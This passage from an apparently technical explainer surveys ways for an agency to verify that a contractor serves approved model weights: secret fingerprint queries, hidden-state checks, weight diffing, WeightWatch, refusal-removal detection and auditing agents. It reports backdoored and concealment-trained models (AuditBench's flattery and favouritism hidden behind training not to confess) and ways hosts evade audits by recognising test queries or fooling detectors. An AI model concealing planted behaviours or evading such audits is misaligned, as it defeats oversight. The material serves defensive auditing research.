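The hash of the approved weights doesn't have to be secret, because the contractor can compute it from the file it holds and can't use it to forge a different file that matches. But the agency must be sure of the hash's *authenticity*, meaning that it is still the value recorded at approval. Anyone able to overwrite that record could replace it with the hash of an altered file, which would then pass. Publishing the hash, for example in a public contract, makes this harder because people with old copies would notice the change.

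The other things a verifier may hold do need secrecy, though for different lengths of time.

| What the verifier keeps | What it protects against | How it leaks | Can the verifier reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret queries with recorded answers | A host that gives test questions special treatment, or an editor who picks a trigger they miss | Through staff or theft before the audit, and to the host as soon as they arrive | Not safely |
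| A secret function of the model's internal states | A host that makes up internal states in order to pass | Gradually, as the host handles more requests under the same secret | Yes, up to a limit |
| The time of the audit and the tester's identity | A host that runs the approved model only during audits | Through fixed schedules, known accounts or unusual bursts of traffic | An account, until the host links it to the verifier |
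| The random choice of what to check | A host that works honestly only where it expects a check | Through early disclosure or a predictable random number generator | No, each check needs a new draw |

Keeping the test questions secret matters more than keeping the recorded answers secret, because the contractor can run the approved model to get the approved answer to any question it sees. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from the distribution of their one-token answers, sorts dishonest providers by how hard they try to evade audits. Some ignore audits, others recognise known audit prompts and send them to the genuine model, and the most determined try to imitate the genuine model's answers. A published list of test questions is useful only against the first group.

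The random choice needs to stay secret for the shortest time. *NanoZK* (2026), a scheme for proving a model's computation layer by layer, lists among its adversaries a provider that knows in advance which layers the auditor will check. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for networks of independent hosts, makes the random choice after the hosts have posted commitments to their work, so the choice can then be public.

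### Building sensitive queries

The agency can safely send each secret query only once, so each one should reveal as much as possible. In two papers, overlapping teams at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Microsoft build queries whose answers are very sensitive to small changes in the weights. They call these queries fingerprints, although they use them to detect changes rather than to prove ownership.

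Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF* (Efficient Sensitive Fingerprinting), define a query's sensitivity as the rate at which the model's output f changes when the weights W change:

S(x) = ‖∂f(x)/∂W‖

Searching directly for queries with a high S is slow because it requires second derivatives across the whole model. Bai and colleagues argue that maximising the size of the activations entering the last layer is enough. In the earlier near-tie example, a small increase in a last-layer weight raised the score for "card" by 0.001 because the activation was 5. With an activation of 50, the same increase would raise it by 0.01. The software starts from a sample text and adjusts it step by step to make the activations larger. For each model, Bai and colleagues generated 2,500 queries and kept the 500 most sensitive.

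For each query, the verifier records the approved model's 50 most likely first tokens and flags the service's answer if it starts with any other token. An honest service that samples only from its top 50 tokens should fail only when numerical noise changes which tokens are at the edge of the list. When an audit uses several queries, a single flagged answer fails the audit, so the verifier picks queries that produce very different activations and are less likely to miss the same change. In one experiment with two queries, this selection raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 88.2%.

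Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, try to tell an altered model from one that merely runs at a different temperature. They look for queries that maximise

J(x) = S(x) − λH(x)

Here H is the *entropy* of the first token, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when the model always gives the same token and grows as its choice becomes less predictable. S now measures how fast H changes with the weights, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The result is a question that the approved model answers almost the same way every time, but that a small edit would unsettle. (B3IT, by contrast, looks for near-ties.)

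Low entropy keeps false alarms down because the probability of getting anything other than the most likely token is at most the entropy, H. Hu and colleagues state a much tighter limit, H divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, but it doesn't hold in general. If a model splits its answers 90% to 10% between two tokens, H is 0.33. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, their limit would be 2.8%, yet the less likely token appears 10% of the time. Their detection test doesn't use this limit, so the mistake doesn't affect the results below.

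The test sends each query up to 100 times and applies two rules to the first tokens of the replies:

- **Unexpected tokens.** Suppose the recorded tokens cover 99.9% of the approved model's replies. The chance of seeing any other token in the first ten replies is about 1%, so the verifier flags the service if one appears that early.
- **Wrong proportions.** Suppose the approved model starts 60% of its replies with "Yes", 30% with "You" and 10% with "No". Lowering the temperature might change these to 78%, 20% and 2%, but it can't put "You" ahead of "Yes". The verifier finds the temperature that fits the replies best, then uses a chi-squared test to check whether the remaining difference is too large to be chance.

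The second rule starts at the 30th reply and runs again after each new one, so an honest service could face it 71 times. If each check had a 5% false alarm rate, the overall rate would be higher than 5%. Hu and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by 71, allowing about 0.07% per check, which keeps the total at roughly 5% or less. This is a simple form of *alpha spending*, which divides a fixed allowance of false alarms among repeated tests.

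Both papers tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the same size as the agency's. The table gives the detection rates with one query and with five.

| Change | ESF, one | ESF, five | RESF, one | RESF, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on ordinary data | 100% | 100% | 81.8% | over 99.9% |
| Adapter trained on ordinary data | 80.0% | 100% | 39.5% | 99.0% |
| Adapter trained on data with a planted trigger | 86.6% | 100% | 34.9% | 96.4% |
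| Quantization to 4 bits | 71.2% | 100% | 62.1% | over 99.9% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 53.6% | 100% | 37.9% | 97.0% |

Across all five models that Bai and colleagues tested, five queries detected at least 99.2% of changes of every type. The method raised no false alarms when the service sampled from at most 50 tokens. When the service sampled from up to 100, the false alarm rate was 11.2% with one query and 2.8% with five. This drop is odd because a rule that flags any single failure should produce more false alarms with more queries. RESF's false alarm rates also fell as queries were added, from at most 1.5% with one to at most 0.5% with five. Before relying on either method, the agency should measure the false alarm rate on servers it trusts.

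It should also record the answers through the whole approved pipeline, because queries this sensitive may well get different answers without the system prompt.

### SVIP, a secret check on hidden states

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SVIP*, used a different kind of secret. They wanted to protect customers who rent computing power from small providers, which might run a smaller model than the customer had paid for. In their scheme, the provider returns the answer along with a compressed version of the model's hidden states, the activations in its last layer. A platform trusted by the customer sets up the check:

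1. The platform trains small networks on the hidden states that the approved model produces.
2. It gives the customer a secret string of 48 bits. The provider receives only an encoded form of this secret.
3. For each prompt, the provider runs the model, combines its hidden states with the encoded secret, and returns about 4 kilobytes of numbers.
4. The customer's computer calculates a target from the prompt and the secret, and a prediction of that target from the provider's numbers. If the two are close enough, the answer passes.

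Sun and colleagues tested five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters against six substitutes with at most 7 billion. With a single prompt, the check wrongly flagged an honest provider 3.0% to 4.4% of the time and passed a substitute less than 3% of the time. The check added less than a hundredth of a second. They calculate that combining 30 prompts makes both error rates negligible.

SVIP checks the customer's real prompts, so there are no special test queries for a provider to recognise, but it still needs a secret. Sun and colleagues found that a cheating provider could defeat the check almost every time if there was no secret, and could eventually learn to pass if the secret stayed the same for too long. They recommend replacing the secret after 400 to 600 prompts and retraining the whole system after 200,000 secrets, or 80 to 120 million prompts. Retraining takes less than an hour and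 a half on one GPU.

The benefits agency can't learn much about selective edits from these results, because the substitutes were entirely different models. After the prepaid-card edit, the hidden states for most questions would be nearly the same as before and would probably pass.

Later work has moved from secrets held by the customer to commitments made by the host. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) argues that SVIP's check comes after the service has answered, so it doesn't tie the returned hidden states to the computation that produced the answer. The paper's protocol makes the host commit to a record of the model's internal features before the verifier's query. *TensorCommitments* (2026) applies commitments to hidden states and blocks of parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that uses public thresholds and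 that anyone can check on an ordinary processor, which would mean the verifier doesn't have to keep a secret.

### Why ordinary-looking queries cost more

Sensitive queries tend to look unlike ordinary text. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. For a small Qwen model, ordinary 20-token snippets had a perplexity of about 20, while RESF's queries averaged about 5,700 and ESF's averaged 5.6 million.

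Bai and colleagues also restricted a version of their queries to stay closer to natural text. This lowered perplexity to 66, but it also lowered the detection rate to 27.6% with one query and 93.4% with five, compared with at least 45.6% and 99.6% for the same model without the restriction. Both teams also tried spreading the optimised tokens through a longer passage of ordinary text. This lowered perplexity to 43 for ESF and 32 for RESF, and they report that the queries still worked well. Bai and colleagues add that cloud platforms currently screen for harmful content rather than odd wording. That may be true of an indifferent host, but a host that is hiding an edit has a reason to screen for odd wording too.

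Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, found that queries more sensitive to tampering than ordinary traffic are also easier for a host to recognise. They tested five methods for image classifiers that return only a label, so the effect may differ in size for language models. One method kept its advantage when the host was looking for a different method's queries. They cite ESF and RESF but tested neither, and they limit their conclusions to the methods, models and kinds of tampering they studied.

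The verifier can make its queries look more like real traffic, but it then needs more of them. In Hoque and colleagues' experiments, modified models changed the labels of the most sensitive queries in 49% of trials, compared with 7.1% for genuine images. For queries designed to blend in better, the rate was 7.2%. For a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels, a verifier would need 216 of these queries or 221 genuine images, so the designed queries had almost no advantage over genuine images.

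For language models, Hu and colleagues compared optimised and unoptimised prompts using the same detector. On a small Qwen model with an adapter trained on trigger data, a single optimised prompt detected the change 42% of the time, compared with 14% for an unoptimised one. If results are independent across prompts, a 95% chance of detection requires six optimised prompts or 20 unoptimised ones. The agency can probably run the extra 14. It could base its audits on ordinary-looking questions and add a few sensitive ones in case the contractor isn't checking.

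### Testing as an ordinary customer

Disguising the questions is of little use if the vendor can recognize an audit by its source or timing. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that a regulator test continuously while posing as a consumer. A vendor that doesn't know when an audit is happening, or which customer is the auditor, can't swap in the approved model just for the audit.

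The benefits agency is well placed to do this if claimants use accounts that it issues. It could create test claimants and spread their questions over the month, at times when real claimants write. These questions would also pass through the contractor's real system prompt and filters. But an ordinary claimant can't set the temperature or see log-probabilities, so the agency couldn't run the most sensitive output tests this way. It could still run them through its official account, though the contractor may recognise them.

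False alarms add up over repeated audits, so continuous testing also needs a way to control them. The full paper under the same title, by Richter, He and colleagues (2024), does this with a method called *testing by betting*. The verifier starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the service behaves differently from the approved model. The bet is set up so that, on average, the stake can't grow if the service is honest. The verifier flags the service when the stake reaches 20. An honest service has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever being flagged, however long the testing continues. If an altered service multiplies the stake by 1.35 with each batch of questions, the stake reaches 20 after ten batches.

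Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training, making ten altered versions of each. They compared the toxicity of the altered and original models' answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of trials, using up to 2,000 answers per trial and keeping the false alarm rate below 5%. The test only detects changes in the behaviour it scores, so a toxicity score would not reveal a recommendation for a prepaid card.

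In this method, the verifier sends each new question to both the service and its own copy of the approved model, so it never has to reuse a question and has no recorded answers to protect.

### A budget for 1,000 queries

Suppose the agency recorded the approved model's answers to 1,000 secret queries but didn't keep a working copy of the model. If it sends 50 queries in each audit and retires them afterwards, the full set lasts for 20 audits, which is 20 months of monthly audits or 20 days of daily ones.

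The agency retires queries after use because the contractor can log every query it receives. If the agency instead drew 50 at random from the full 1,000 each time, the second audit would have a 93% chance of repeating at least one query from the first. In the twentieth audit, about 31 of the 50 would be repeats. The agency uses up a query the first time it sends it, and sending it again uses up no more, so an RESF audit with 50 queries could involve 5,000 requests but use up only 50 of the 1,000.

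Queries can remain effective after others in the same pool leak. Bai and colleagues gave half of a query pool to a simulated adversary. The leaked queries eventually detected nothing when used one at a time, but the detection rate for the others fell only slightly. This suggests that the agency should divide its queries into sealed batches, so that an employee who prepares one audit doesn't see the queries for the next. Bai and colleagues also assume that a trusted third party will hand out queries for public use, but a dishonest host could request some too.

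Whether the agency can make more queries depends on what it kept at approval:

- **A full copy of the model.** It can write new questions and record the approved answers whenever it likes. It can also build new sensitive queries, which requires the weights. Hu and colleagues needed about eight hours on two GPUs to make 100 for a 7-billion-parameter model, so 1,000 would take a little over three days. ESF took about five minutes per candidate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. If the agency kept one candidate in five, as Bai and colleagues did, 1,000 queries would take about 17 days.
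- **Only the hash.** If the approved model is still available from its publisher, the agency can download it again, check the hash and proceed as above. This won't work for a privately fine-tuned version that only the contractor holds.
- **Only recorded answers.** The stock is limited to the original 1,000. Asking the deployed service for new reference answers would treat any edit already in place as approved.

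After an authorised update, the agency can no longer rely on its recorded answers, even for queries it has never sent. With a copy of the updated model, it can record new answers to the unused questions, but it should build new sensitive queries because it tuned the old ones to the previous weights.

### When no query reaches the trigger

Secrecy stops the contractor from treating the test questions differently, but it doesn't make them more likely to be about payment without a bank account. If one question in 10,000 reveals the prepaid-card edit, an audit of 50 random questions has a 0.5% chance of including one. All 1,000 questions together have a 9.5% chance, even if nobody outside the agency sees them in advance. Choosing questions by topic could raise the share that reveal the edit to 1%, which would give a 95% chance of including at least one after six such audits. Keeping the topic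 list secret helps a little, because an adversary then has more difficulty choosing a trigger that the list leaves out.

ESF and RESF probably don't offer a way round this. They detected models with planted triggers using queries that weren't designed around those triggers, but the queries were probably picking up the fine-tuning in general rather than the trigger. Both papers planted the trigger by fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, of which 4,500 were ordinary. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adapters trained only on ordinary examples were about as easy to detect as those with the trigger.

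ESF's theory has the same gap as B3IT's, because Bai and colleagues' proof covers only random changes to the weights. Their main experiments also don't include an editor who tries to leave all other answers unchanged, although the contractor would have every reason to do this.

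## What can a verifier learn by comparing the two sets of weights?

With weight access, the agency can look for the prepaid-card edit in the file itself instead of relying on a test question to trigger it. Comparing hashes shows in a few minutes at most whether anything changed, but finding out what a change does is much harder, and every method for it produces errors. Both checks assume that the agency is reading the same file that is used to answer claimants, which comparing files cannot establish.

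### Did anything change?

If the contractor serves the approved file as it is, the agency can compare the file's hash with the one it recorded at approval. A mismatch shows that the files differ, but not which bits differ or whether those bits belong to weights, because model files also contain metadata, such as the model's name and the rules for splitting text into tokens.

Two people who convert the same model with llama.cpp can get different file hashes from identical weights, because the program can write a file path from the operator's computer into the metadata. Liu and Tsai (2026) encountered this problem in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* when they tried to reproduce published model files, and they avoided it by hashing each weight matrix separately. An agency with a full copy of the baseline can do the same, which also gives it a list of the matrices that changed.

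The verifier should still compare the metadata, because some of it affects the model's answers. For example, the metadata includes the chat template, which is the fixed text that the software wraps around each message. Liu and Tsai cite backdoors that other researchers planted in the template alone.

The check can still work if the file format changes. For one model, repeating the publisher's conversion from the developer's format to 16-bit GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, reproduced the published file bit for bit. With a newer version of the converter, the weights still matched and only the metadata differed. If the contractor needs another format, the agency can convert its own copy with the same program and compare the results.

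### Why quantization breaks the hash check

People who run open models on their own computers often download a 4-bit copy made by a third party, but the developer's signature covers only the full-precision original. The agency would have the same problem if it approved the 16-bit file and the contractor served a 4-bit version. It could quantize its own copy and compare hashes, but an honest contractor's file might still not match.

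The GGUF formats that Liu and Tsai studied divide the weights into blocks. Each block has a scale, each weight has a whole-number code, and the stored weight is roughly scale × code. The program searches for the scale that loses the least accuracy. Suppose one machine finds a scale of 0.00999 and another finds 0.01001. For an original weight of 0.035, the first machine computes 0.035 / 0.00999 = 3.504 and stores the code 4. The second computes 3.497 and stores 3.

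Machines can compute different values for the scale because some of them multiply and add in a single step. With three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.11 = 1.2321 rounds to 1.23, and subtracting 1.23 leaves 0. A processor that rounds only after the subtraction gets 0.0021. Liu and Tsai quantized a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the default settings on an Apple computer and on a Linux machine with an x86 processor (the Intel and AMD design). For three of the four formats they tried, the output differed between the two machines. Repeating the conversion on the same machine with the same build of the program always produced the same file.

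A verifier that knows the exact set-up can therefore still demand an exact match, but publishers rarely disclose the set-up. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai found usable files in 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. For 148 of these, the original weights and any calibration data were available. None of the 198 listed the compiler settings and type of processor used for the conversion, and only 19 gave the version of the program.

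They then tried to reproduce the 4-bit and 8-bit files of four models with unusually detailed pages. They couldn't reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the pages alone. The pages left out the compiler's rounding setting and, for some models, the list of which matrices get which precision. Once they added these details, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on the x86 machine. The eighth came from an older version of the program and never matched.

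Calibration data was another obstacle. Some conversions use statistics on which weights matter most, which the publisher collects by running the model on sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics for one model from the same text, and none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but these differences changed 141 of the model's 335 weight arrays. The publisher therefore has to supply the statistics, not just the text they came from.

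Most of this is easy to fix for new files. Turning off the combined multiply-and-add step made each of the four formats come out identical on both machines, with no measurable loss of quality. As of September 2026, llama.cpp still didn't turn it off by default.

More simply, the benefits agency could quantize the model itself and approve the 4-bit file after testing it. This file then becomes the baseline, and an ordinary hash check works again. If the contractor quantizes the model instead, a signature on its file shows only who made it. The contractor could have edited the weights during the conversion, so the agency should repeat the conversion before approving the result.

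### What a tolerance gives away

A verifier that can't reproduce the conversion might decide to accept small differences. Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering would then go undetected. They expressed each weight's change in standard deviations of the weights in its matrix. Between two honest conversions to the same 4-bit format, 0.22% of the weights differed, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a weight's 4-bit code by one step typically changed the weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as much. The verifier can therefore count the weights that changed by more than 0.1 standard deviations and flag the file if there are too many.

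Honest conversions also produce a few changes this large, and the number depends on the set-ups. The less the verifier knows about the contractor's set-up, the higher it has to set the limit. The table shows how many randomly scattered one-step changes could go unnoticed among the tested model's 1.1 billion 4-bit weights.

| What the verifier knows about the honest conversion | Changes that can go unnoticed |
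|---|---|
| Every detail, so it can repeat the conversion exactly | None |
| The set-up, but it can't repeat the conversion | About 200,000 |
| Only that the set-up was one of several known ones | About 2 million |

Two million is just under 0.2% of those weights. If the same share applied to the agency's model, about 16 million of its 8 billion weights could change without raising an alarm.

Random changes are also easier to detect than targeted ones. Liu and Tsai found that a targeted edit could change a model's answer to a chosen question and still pass all their statistical tests. They therefore recommend exact reproduction wherever possible, since changing a single code changes the hash. But exact reproduction only confirms that the conversion was honest. If someone tampered with the 16-bit original, an honest conversion carries the tampering over.

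### Which inputs does the change respond to?

Once the agency knows that the weights have changed, it can subtract the baseline and study ΔW. In terms of its singular value decomposition, with input directions v, output directions u and strengths σ, the change in the layer's output for an input a is

ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

Each rank-1 piece changes the output only to the extent that the input points along its v. The small edit that made a 2×2 matrix send (1, 0) to (0, 1) has a ΔW with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which decomposes into a single piece with v = (1, 0), u = (−0.71, 0.71) and σ = 1.41. From v and u, the verifier can tell which input the edit affects and which way the output moves, without trying any inputs. In a real model, v and u are lists of thousands of numbers that a reader can't interpret, so the verifier still has to find out which texts they correspond to.

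WeightWatch, the method that Zhong and Raghunathan developed, does this by running text through the altered model:

1. It computes ΔW for two matrices in each layer, the ones whose outputs feed directly into the activations that later layers use.
2. It keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each, or 40 per layer.
3. It runs ordinary conversations through the model. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activations.
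4. It flags a new input if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widens the range to include it.

The verifier doesn't need to know the trigger or have any of the training data. It can also estimate the false alarm rate in advance. Among n ordinary inputs, the latest has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the rate is at most about 2.6% after 100,000 inputs and 0.26% after a million.

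Besides the backdoored models, the tests covered models that had gone through *unlearning*, which is training meant to make a model forget a topic. For these models, the tests measured whether WeightWatch flagged questions about the forgotten topic.

| Models | Share of relevant conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors from adapters, five trigger types | 100% for four types, 66.67% for the fifth | 0.20% to 0.42% |
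| Backdoors from full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93.33% to 100% | 0.56% to 0.60% |
| Backdoors from reinforcement learning, five models | 99.81% on average | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and hacking | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Unlearned harmful content | 95.42% | 0.90% |

WeightWatch detected backdoors at far higher rates than BEAT, the output-only method in the comparison. On the five reinforcement-learning models, BEAT detected between 0.32% and 31.95% of triggered prompts at a 2% false alarm rate, while WeightWatch flagged at least 98.72% of them with fewer false alarms. The conversations in this test were more varied than the ones BEAT's developers had used, which made the task harder for BEAT.

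The paper's text gives a range of 93% to 100% for backdoors, which excludes the 66.67% result. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. The recorded ranges therefore included activations from those words, so later uses didn't stand out. A rerun with different trigger words gave a much better result.

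The prepaid-card edit could go undetected in the same way. Its trigger is a question that real claimants ask, so if the agency calibrated WeightWatch on real traffic, the triggered conversations would widen the ranges, and later ones would raise no alarm. The agency would do better to read the conversations that set the highest and lowest values. When Zhong and Raghunathan read these for the model that had unlearned Harry Potter, they found many conversations about Harry Potter.

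They also applied this approach to three popular open models, using a million conversations and a language model to summarise the extremes for each direction. For Qwen 2.5, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama 3.1. Qwen did use the most emoji, in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, against 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

Finding nothing in these summaries is weak evidence that nothing is there. Political content made up between 1.74% and 3.74% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, yet none of the summaries of its directions mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the data may not have changed the model's behaviour. Payment without a bank account is also a much narrower topic than Harry Potter, so text about it might not reach the extremes of any direction.

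WeightWatch works best with a copy of the baseline. When it decomposed the altered weights without subtracting the baseline, detection ranged from perfect for some models to almost random for others.

### Getting the model to describe the change

A verifier can also take the strongest piece from the decomposition of each ΔW, add only that piece to the baseline, and question the resulting model. This is *rank-one truncation*, one of two methods in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) tested it on AuditBench, the set of models that Shenoy and colleagues used for their introspection adapters.

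Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used adapters to train each of 14 behaviours into four models, making 56 models in all. The behaviours range from flattering every user to giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained two models on transcripts of 3,000 conversations that showed it and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other two on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

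The changes in these models are concentrated in very few directions. A common measure of this is the *stable rank*,

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

If a ΔW has singular values of 3, 1 and 1, its exact rank is 3 but its stable rank is 11/9, or about 1.2. In the AuditBench adapters, the stable rank was mostly between 1 and 2. Rank-one truncation rests on a guess that the strongest piece contains the planted behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training against confessing. If so, discarding the weaker pieces leaves a model that has the behaviour and will admit to it. The developers acknowledge that this guess is speculative, since there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate the two.

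To test it, they asked each truncated model 15 general questions that invited a confession. A language model acting as investigator read the answers and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 85% to 98% of the time for models trained on documents, but 18% to 38% for models trained on transcripts. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, ordinary questioning of the full models succeeded 35.5% of the time overall, so truncation gave no clear benefit on the transcript models.

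There are two likely reasons for the gap. First, the documents describe the behaviour in words, which the model can repeat, while the transcripts only demonstrate it. Even before the training against confessing, the document models confessed 59% of the time and the transcript models 10.5%. Truncation can at best undo that training, so it can't get a confession from a model that could never describe its own behaviour. Second, the changes in the transcript models were less concentrated, so the strongest piece may not have separated the behaviour from the training against confessing. Nobody has tested the two explanations separately.

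The prepaid-card edit is closer to the transcript case, because a contractor would probably train the model on examples of the answers it wanted and would have no reason to write documents describing the scheme. Truncation also did poorly on several behaviours that, like this one, appear only in particular situations. Each AuditBench model also has only one hidden behaviour. On another model, which had learned 52 biases, keeping one piece revealed none of them, and keeping two or three pieces revealed three.

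It is also unclear how much access to the weights helped. The truncation tests used GPT-5 as the investigator, while Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare other tools, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The best tool in their study, which needed no access to the weights, used a second model to write openings of texts for the audited model to continue. It succeeded 82.6% to 86.6% of the time on the document models. Naphade and colleagues report that their second method, which compares the two models' scores for each possible next token, matched truncation. None of the tools gained more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary questioning on the hardest group in AuditBench, the transcript models with the stronger training against confessing.

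Of the AuditBench behaviours, favouring Anthropic researchers is the most like the prepaid-card edit, because it depends on who is asking. Ordinary questioning rarely found it, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation did work. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with the milder training against confessing.

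The agency could have both the baseline and the deployed model write a few thousand questions as claimants would, then look for topics that only the deployed model keeps raising. This might not work for every edit. Lamerton and Roger's scripted audits included a similar technique but revealed nothing about the secret loyalty unless the auditor knew the politician's name.

### Testing for the removal of refusals

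A verifier worried about one particular change can look for that change alone. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* describes a test for whether someone has removed a model's refusals. The test combines a signal from the activations with one from the weights.

For the activation signal, the auditor runs 500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through the reference model (the trusted original) and records the activations at the last token. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a refusal direction r for each layer. For any model M,

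gap(M) = average over the middle layers of (mean harmful activation − mean harmless activation)·r

The signal is the ratio

ρ = gap(deployed model) / gap(reference)

If the refusals are intact, ρ is near 1, and it falls towards 0 as they disappear. For the weight signal, the auditor takes the same kinds of matrices as WeightWatch, from the middle layers, and computes the share of each ΔW that its strongest piece accounts for:

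E₁ = average over these matrices of σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

For each matrix, this share is 1 divided by the stable rank, so E₁ is close to 1 when the changes are nearly rank 1. The auditor then rescales both signals so that they measure standard deviations from the average of a comparison group, and adds them:

s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

A model with ρ one standard deviation below average and E₁ one and a half above scores 2.5.

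The evaluation used 57 public checkpoints with their refusals removed and 37 with harmless changes, mostly ordinary fine-tunes, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and a DeepSeek variant of Qwen. The combined score had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for ρ alone and 0.90 for E₁ alone. To test how well the threshold transfers, the study set it on all but one family and applied it to the family left out. This detected 90% of the altered checkpoints and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. The balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless checkpoints passed) was 0.89.

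The signals compensate for each other's weaknesses. Some ways of removing refusals barely affect ρ but still leave a concentrated change in the weights, which E₁ detects. However, E₁ reacts to any concentrated change, and in one experiment it reached 1.0 after training that strengthened a model's refusals. The 37 harmless checkpoints included no models with strengthened refusals and no quantized copies, so the false alarm rate could be higher in practice.

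Both signals depend on the reference. A file compared with itself gives ΔW = 0 and ρ = 1, even if someone altered it beforehand. Choosing the wrong reference by mistake does less harm. When the study compared one altered chat model with the version from before chat training, instead of with the original chat model, E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for detection. But if the reference has also lost its refusals, there is little difference left to measure. The agency avoids this problem if it got its baseline from the publisher.

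The study also found that an adversary who knows the detector and controls the weights can produce a model that passes the audit and still answers harmful requests, though it showed this for only one small model.

### An auditing agent that had the training data

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, had an AI agent judge whether a model's fine-tuning was malicious. In their scenario, a company wants to detect harmful changes that customers make through its fine-tuning service before it releases the resulting model. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, had the customer's training data and could send questions to the original and fine-tuned models, but it couldn't read either model's weights.

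They tested it on five benign fine-tunes and eight attacks from earlier research, including backdoors and models that accepted harmful requests in cipher. The agent audited each fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools, over 1,400 audits in total, and rated the risk from 0 to 10 each time. The table shows how often it detected the attacks when the threshold allowed a 1% false alarm rate.

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected |
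|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| All of these, plus data summaries, tailored tests and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The full set of tools let the agent work out from the data how to reveal the attack. With one cipher, for example, it learned the code from the training examples and used it to ask both models a harmful question. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer.

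The 56.2% detection rate depends heavily on a single false alarm. There were 100 audits of benign models for each set of tools, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. A threshold strict enough to avoid it lowers the detection rate to 6.2%. Some of the high scores for benign models also reflected real problems, because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

Repeating the audit improved detection. Egler and colleagues had another agent review the results of ten separate audits and investigate further if necessary. When the agents could use only the training data and questions to both models, this method detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

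The agency probably wouldn't do as well against its contractor, because it wouldn't have the training data. Without it, the agent in this study found almost nothing by questioning the two models. The agency does have both sets of weights, which the agent lacked. Egler and colleagues expect that tools for examining the models' internals would improve detection, but they didn't test any.

### Forbidden changes and permitted ones

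The agency's contract determines how much of this it needs. If the contract forbids any change that the agency hasn't approved, one altered weight is a breach, and an exact comparison will detect it regardless of what the edit does or how well the editor disguised it. The agency can have the approved file restored the same day without knowing what the change did. It may still want to know, so that it can find the claimants who got bad advice, but that can wait until the altered model is out of service.

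Interpretation is more useful to a verifier that allows changes. Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 modified checkpoints, and 50 of them have lost their refusals. If the refusal audit performed as it did on unfamiliar families, it would flag 45 of the 50 and about 105 of the other 950. Human reviewers could then start with about 150 checkpoints instead of 1,000. But the audit would miss five checkpoints that had lost their refusals, so a low score justifies reviewing a checkpoint later but not approving it without review.

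When the contractor proposes an update, the agency can use interpretation to decide which parts to test most closely, then go back to exact comparison once it has approved the new file.

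## Can a change be provably undetectable?

All the tests described so far miss some changes. A better test might catch more of them, but for certain changes, cryptographers have proved that no practical test can work. Their theorems about verifiers who can inspect the weights assume that the verifier has no approved copy to compare the model with, so whether the theorems apply to the benefits agency depends largely on what it kept at approval.

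### What "undetectable" means

Cryptographers define the term with a guessing game. A referee secretly tosses a coin and hands the verifier either a clean model or a backdoored one. The verifier then says which it thinks it has. Its *advantage* is

advantage = |Pr(says "backdoored" | backdoored model) − Pr(says "backdoored" | clean model)|

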